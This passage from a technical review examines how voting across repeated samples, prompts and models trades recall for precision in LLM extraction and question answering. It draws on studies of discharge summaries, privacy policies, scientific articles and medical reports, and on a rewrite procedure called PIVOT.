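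The last two columns correspond to precision and recall. For every 100 questions, one run of GPT-5 gives about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The filter gives about 49 right and 7 wrong, and leaves 44 questions blank. It avoids about 14 wrong answers but loses about 31 right ones, and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.63. If a blank does no harm, the filter is worth using with GPT-5 only when a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Llama, which had more errors to remove, the threshold is about 1.4.

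A stricter agreement filter again raises precision and lowers recall. When three of five GPT-5 runs had to agree, 75.3% of the questions got an answer, and 84.1% of those answers were right. When all five had to agree, 48.1% got an answer, and 90.2% of those were right. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 63% to 43%.

The filter can't remove mistakes that every run repeats. Mehta counted a question as consistently wrong if the ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions and the majority answer was wrong. This happened on 5.5% of the questions for Llama, 9% for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 10% for Claude. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so voting might correct a larger share of Llama's errors. The true shares are probably a little lower, because about 30% of the consistently wrong answers to the hardest questions were right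 in substance but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

For Gemini, agreement on the actions predicted a correct answer better than agreement on the answer did. Its ten runs took at most two paths on 61% of the questions, and the majority answer was right on about 85% of those. When three runs gave the same answer, it was right 73.4% of the time, although the different number of runs makes the comparison uneven. Runs that reach the same answer by different paths may deserve less trust than the answers alone suggest.

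### How temperature changes the filter

Suppose one run gives the right answer with probability p and a particular wrong answer with probability w. Three independent runs all give the right answer with probability p³ and all give that wrong answer with probability w³. Requiring all three to agree therefore changes the odds of right against wrong from p/w to (p/w)³, which raises the odds if p is greater than w and lowers them if p is less than w.

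For a yes-or-no choice with a score gap z, p/w is exp(z / T), so the odds after the filter are exp(3z / T). A single answer sampled at a third of the temperature has the same odds. The filter's extra precision comes from leaving most of the close calls blank, while a colder model answers every question.

Take 100 invented yes-or-no questions. The right answer leads by a gap of 3 on 60 of them and by a gap of 1 on 20, and it trails by 1 on the other 20. These are the expected results of answering only when three samples agree:

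| Temperature | One sample, right | Answered | Right, among answered | Right, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 80.0% | 94.6% | 81.7% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 77.2% | 68.3% | 88.0% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 45.0% | 86.1% | 38.7% |

At the lowest temperature, the three samples agree on nearly everything, including about 17 wrong answers, so the filter hardly improves on a single sample. At T = 1, about 8 wrong answers pass the filter. At T = 2, only about 6 do, but the filter also discards many answers that the model had learned well, and precision falls slightly. Requiring all three samples to agree therefore amounts to a different rule at each temperature, as does any vote threshold other than one half.

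Mehta's small temperature test is consistent with this. It ran 20 of the questions five times at each of three temperatures. Accuracy moved by at most two points for each of the four models, or two runs out of 100. At T = 0, Claude and Gemini took a single path on every question, with accuracy of 85% and 75% respectively, so a filter on disagreement would probably have missed all their wrong answers. At T = 0.7 they took 1.7 and 2.2 paths on average, which would have given the filter some disagreement to detect.

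Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at T = 0.7, and varied only after Mehta also limited sampling with a top-p of 0.95. GPT-5 took between 1.4 and 1.6 paths at all three temperatures, but users report that it rejects a temperature setting, so its figures may not be evidence about temperature.

### Rewriting the questions that stay unstable

A blank answer also identifies a question that needs a different approach. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, designed a procedure called PIVOT that rewrites such questions. It works as follows:

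1. Draw two answers. If they match, return that answer.
2. If they differ, draw two more. If the new pair matches, return its answer, which now has more votes than any other.
3. If the second pair also differs, have the model rewrite the question in simpler words, solve the new version once and return the result.

This takes two, four or six model calls. PIVOT compares only two answers at a time because stricter tests miss too many problems that the model gets right. On a set of olympiad problems, 87.5% of those solved correctly passed a test that required two matching answers, but only 69.5% passed one that required six.

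Lin and colleagues grouped problems by the results of these checks, then tested each method on every group using Qwen3-8B at T = 0.6.

| Problems | One answer | Vote of six | Rewrite, then one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, first pair matched | 94.2% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| MATH, both pairs differed | 33.3% | 39.7% | 68.3% |
| Olympiad, first pair matched | 63.4% | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| Olympiad, both pairs differed | 4.1% | 4.1% | 27.8% |

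Rewriting was much better than voting where the answers were unstable and slightly worse where they were stable. Over seven sets of mathematics problems, PIVOT averaged 75.8%, compared with 68.9% for a vote among six answers and 61.3% for a single answer. When Lin and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length, PIVOT's lead over the vote shrank from 6.9 points to 4.2, so some of the gain may have come from simpler questions whose solutions fit within the limit. The average also gives two sets of 30 problems the same weight as sets of several hundred, so a few problems can move it noticeably.

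On the olympiad problems, PIVOT was right 61.9% of the time, while the six original answers included a right one only 59.5% of the time. On MATH, the figures were 92.8% and 91.6%. The margins are small, but a method that only selects from the six answers could not have scored above 59.5% or 91.6%. Rewriting can exceed those limits because it produces answers that the original wording didn't.

A rewrite can also lose information. One question gave the membership of a football club and a table tennis club and asked for the chance that a football player belonged to both. The model's shorter version left out all the numbers, and its answer changed from the correct 0.8 to 1/3. On the unstable olympiad problems, rewriting turned 31.0% of answers from wrong to right and 2.8% from right to wrong. A prompt that asked the model to keep every detail cut the right-to-wrong changes to 1.4% and kept nearly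 all of the gain.

Lin and colleagues didn't test extraction, where the document is the evidence and paraphrasing it might drop a name or an amount. Rewording the instruction, or asking about one disputed item separately, would be safer than paraphrasing the document.

PIVOT still accepts a wrong answer that appears twice in a row. In one run on 675 olympiad problems, the first two answers matched on 475, and 128 of those were wrong, just over half of the 249 errors that remained. A different model might catch some of them, since Tan, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. However, in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were wrong on 23% of the hard science questions on which they all agreed.

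## Changing the prompt or the model: discharge summaries and privacy policies

Repeated samples show how much one model's output varies under one prompt. They can't show how the output would change if the developer reworded the prompt or switched models. Either change can alter an extraction even without sampling.

### Three prompts and two models

Murin (2026), *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, tested changes to the prompt and the model on hospital discharge summaries, which sum up a patient's stay. For each summary, the models had to fill in 17 flags, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury, and choose one main reason for admission from 47 tags. Each flag could be "yes", "no" if the summary explicitly ruled it out, or "not documented" if the summary didn't mention it.

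Murin ran three prompts on the same 1,500 notes with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano and the larger gpt-5.4, at temperature zero and without a reasoning mode. The prompts called for the same output, but one described the task in continuous prose, one had the model quote the relevant passages before answering, and one was a questionnaire.

Nobody marked these notes by hand, so the results measure agreement, not precision or recall. For the flags, Murin used Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. The correction matters because most flags are "not documented" on most notes. If two prompts each give that value on 95% of notes and "yes" on the rest, they will agree on 90.5% of notes by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47.

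| Field | Between prompts, smaller model | Between prompts, larger model | Between models, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags with three values (median kappa) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| Flags with "no" and "not documented" merged (median kappa) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Main reason for admission (same tag) | 68% to 74% | 88% to 89% | 52% to 54% |

The smaller model's figures for the main reason come from a larger set of 6,500 notes. In every row, changing the model altered the output more than changing the prompt did.

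### "No" or "not documented"

Most of the disagreement over flags was between "no" and "not documented". With the smaller model, this pair accounted for 69% of the disagreements between prompts, while 29% were between "yes" and "not documented" and only 2% were between "yes" and "no".

Merging categories always removes some disagreements, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose. The larger model gained the most. On acute kidney injury, kappa among its three prompts was about 40 points lower than the smaller model's before the merger and 6 points higher after it. The larger model was more consistent than the smaller one about whether a patient had the condition, but less consistent about whether the note had ruled it out.

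Someone who only wants a list of each patient's conditions can therefore ignore more than two-thirds of the disagreements. Murin suggests merging the two values for the unstable flags afterwards, or asking separately whether the note rules the condition out. Either takes less compute than drawing more samples.

Agreement between prompts was high where the categories were concrete. With the smaller model, pairs of prompts produced the same answer on 96% to 97% of notes for how independently the patient could function, but on only 70% to 84% for the patient's condition at discharge. The model defaulted to "unchanged" more often with some prompts than with others.

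### The main reason for admission

Murin concludes that changing the prompt changes the main reason on about one note in eight, and changing the model changes it on nearly half. The one-in-eight figure holds only for the larger model. With the smaller one, a different prompt changed the main reason on 26% to 32% of notes.

Some of the difference between the models may be an improvement. Catch-all tags such as "other" made up 44% of the smaller model's tags and 26% of the larger one's. If the larger model correctly replaced "other" with a specific reason, that counts as a disagreement even though the answer got better. Without a reference list, there is no way to tell which disagreements are improvements.

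Murin then ran the smaller model with the prose prompt on 331,793 admissions. If the rates in the sample hold, the evidence-first prompt would have given a different main reason for about 86,000 of them, and the questionnaire would have done so for about 100,000.

Three engineers working separately would probably get even lower agreement, because an automated procedure had already rewritten the questionnaire prompt where its answers differed from those of both other prompts. On a set of 150 notes, the rewriting cut these disagreements from 547 to 75.

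### Why more samples wouldn't settle it

At temperature zero the model makes no random draws, so when two prompts give different flags, it is because they lead to different scores. Hosted models still vary a little at temperature zero, and Murin didn't repeat any run to measure how much. That variation might account for some of the close calls, but it is very unlikely to change the main reason on nearly half the notes.

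Drawing many samples at a higher temperature wouldn't remove the disagreement either. When a flag is a single choice among three values, the most common answer among many samples is the greedy answer, so voting under each of the two prompts would produce disagreements as often as greedy decoding did. This is only roughly true of the prompt that asks for quotations first, because different samples may quote different passages.

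A developer can instead pool samples from several prompts, but the majority vote then depends on temperature, even for a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose an item has a score gap of 3 under one prompt, −0.5 under another and −1 under a third, and a very large number of samples is split equally among the three prompts.

| Temperature | q, first prompt | q, second prompt | q, third prompt | Share of the pooled votes |
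|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The pooled majority leaves the item out at the two lower temperatures but includes it at T = 1, because raising the temperature pulls the weak rejections from two prompts toward one half faster than it weakens the strong acceptance from the third. Taking a majority within each prompt and then a majority of the three results leaves the item out at every temperature, so the result depends on the choice of prompts but not on the temperature.

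The model can also make the same error under all three prompts. Among 6,500 notes, 150 had a billing code for acute kidney injury but were not flagged by the smaller model under any prompt, and 103 were flagged under all three prompts but had no billing code. Billing codes are not a perfect reference, but at least some of these disagreements are probably model errors that a vote among the prompts could not correct.

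### Entries from a privacy policy

A different model may find items that the first one tends to leave out. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that checks whether an AI agent handles personal data as described in its provider's privacy policy. The tool first turns the policy into entries, each with a type of data and the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each do this separately, and the tool keeps the entries that at least three of them produce.

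The vote kept ten entries from Anthropic's privacy policy. Gemini found the fewest, so Zheng and colleagues ran it four more times on that policy at its maximum temperature of 2.0.

| Model and setting | Entries produced | Of those, among the ten that won the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, default | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, default | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini, default | 7 | 7 |
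| Gemini, T = 2.0, four runs | 7, 10, 7 and 9 | 6, 9, 6 and 8 |

The four runs at T = 2.0 averaged 8.25 entries, of which 7.25 were among the ten on the vote's list. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that a vote across models captures more of a policy than one model sampled at high temperature. If the vote's list is the reference, Gemini's precision fell from 1.00 at the default temperature to 0.88 at T = 2.0, while its recall rose from 0.70 to about 0.73. The gain in recall is a quarter of one entry, and two of the four runs at T = 2.0 found fewer of the ten than the default run.

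This test covered only one policy and one model, and the researchers chose the pair because Gemini had done badly on it. A model picked for an unusually poor result will often do better on the next attempt at any temperature, and there was only one default run to compare with.

The four runs also weren't pooled, although a union is the natural way to use hot samples. The default run missed three of the ten entries: device and connection information, usage information, and log information. The best hot run missed only one, so it must have found at least two of those three, and a union of the four runs might have contained all ten. The test shows that a single hot answer from Gemini was usually shorter than the other models' answers, but repeated sampling might still have closed the gap.

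Zheng and colleagues point out that more entries didn't necessarily mean more correct ones. Claude's two extra entries on Anthropic's policy may be true details, finer divisions of the same data or mistakes. On Google's policy for Gemini, eight of Claude's 20 entries failed the vote. The vote can also discard a true entry. OpenAI's policy mentions data from temporary chats in the section on how long the company keeps data, but the vote dropped this entry because only DeepSeek extracted it.

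Zheng and colleagues calculate how much confidence a vote deserves. If M models each judge an entry correctly with probability α, and m of them accept it, the chance that the entry belongs in the list is

1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, the formula gives 0.94. It assumes that an entry is equally likely to be true or false before the vote and that the models err independently. Zheng and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised, because models may share training data, and consider it even less suitable for samples from one model at a high temperature. They estimated α at between 0.82 and 0.98 by comparing each model with a vote that included it, so these estimates are probably too high.

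### Research articles and several models

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, by Romanov, Bax and Niederer, gives the clearest evidence that different models can make errors in different places. On one of the 18 articles about calcium binding, a paper from 1987, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. On another from the same year, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

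On eight of the articles, the researchers also replaced the expert's prompt with prompts that the models had written for themselves. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%, but its five runs under the new prompt all scored between 90.1% and 90.7%, so repeating the extraction with that prompt would not have revealed the drop.

These scores cover only the measurements in the reference table, and the models also returned many others. GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the expected rows but added 2.7 extra rows for each expected one. If every extra row counts as false, its precision is about 0.27. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 95.4% of the expected rows, with a precision of about 0.33 by the same calculation. The extra rows often held real data from the article that didn't answer the question, so the low precision mostly reflects irrelevant rows rather than invented ones, though a researcher would still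 have to sort through them.

Romanov, Bax and Niederer compared voting within one model with voting across models on a different task. The models judged whether ten articles on brain organoids, which are small lab-grown pieces of brain-like tissue, met each of 23 reporting recommendations. Two human reviewers agreed on 79.1% of the 230 judgments, and the results below cover only those judgments.

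- Five runs of one model, combined by majority vote, matched the reviewers on 89.2% of judgments.
- One run from each of three different models matched on 92.1%.
- One run from each of five different models matched on 93.3%.

The first and last figures differ by about seven judgments out of 182. Each model also used a prompt it had written itself, so the vote across models was also a vote across prompts, and the gain could come from either.

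When all five of one model's runs gave the same answer, it matched the reviewers' 93.2% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a four-to-one split and 55.2% for three to two. Returning only unanimous answers would have left 7.4% of judgments undecided for GPT-5.5 and 18.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority answer across five models matched the reviewers' about as often as one model's unanimous answers did, and left no judgments undecided. This comparison is approximate because, according to their caption, the figures on split votes cover only "yes" answers. The researchers don't report how often the five different models were unanimous.

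Comparing models also exposed mistakes in the reference table, including a wrong conversion factor, because nearly every model's output contradicted the same entries. A mistake shared by all the models would have produced the same pattern, so the researchers had to check each disputed entry against the articles.

### What unanimity leaves blank

The share of fields left undecided depends on how much the models' errors overlap. For example, if five hypothetical models each answer 90% of yes-or-no fields correctly and a rule accepts only unanimous answers, more fields are left undecided when the models make their errors on different fields.

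| How the errors overlap | Undecided | Right, among answered | Right, among all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 41% | more than 99.9% | 59% |
| All five are wrong on the same 5% of fields, and the other errors are independent | 23% | 94% | 72% |
| All five make exactly the same errors | 0% | 90% | 90% |

When the models' errors are independent, requiring unanimity is extremely precise but leaves two in five fields empty. As the errors overlap more, the rule leaves fewer fields empty but catches fewer mistakes. A low share of empty fields may therefore mean that the models are good or that they make too many of the same mistakes for agreement to catch them.

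*Automated structured data extraction from intraoperative echocardiography reports using large language models* describes a medical test of this rule. Five open models extracted three heart measurements from 600 reports of ultrasound scans made during surgery. Answers that all five models agreed on were right 99.4% of the time for findings before the operation and 97.9% for findings after it. The answer with the most votes was right less often, 96.1% and 93.7% of the time respectively, but accepting it filled in the most fields.

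The summary of that study doesn't give the share of fields that the unanimous rule left undecided, but its figures set a minimum. Any right answer that wins unanimously also wins under the looser rule, so the unanimous rule can't have got more than 96.1% of the earlier findings right. If the looser rule's accuracy covers every field, the unanimous rule must have left at least 3% of the earlier findings and 4% of the later ones undecided, and the real shares could be much larger.

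*Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* reports the undecided share directly, but its six models answered 226 multiple-choice questions about eye scans, not extraction tasks.

| Rule | Undecided | Right, among answered | Right, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of six agree | 19.5% | 89.6% | 72.1% |
| One answer has the most votes | 5.8% | 85.4% | 80.5% |

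The looser rule produced 31 more answers, 19 right and 12 wrong. The stricter rule is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

All six models were wrong on eight of the questions, all of them about images. If each model had been right on only 60% of questions and their errors had been independent, all six would have failed together on about one question in the whole set. Adding another model's vote or shuffling the input between calls doesn't help much with a question that is hard for every model.
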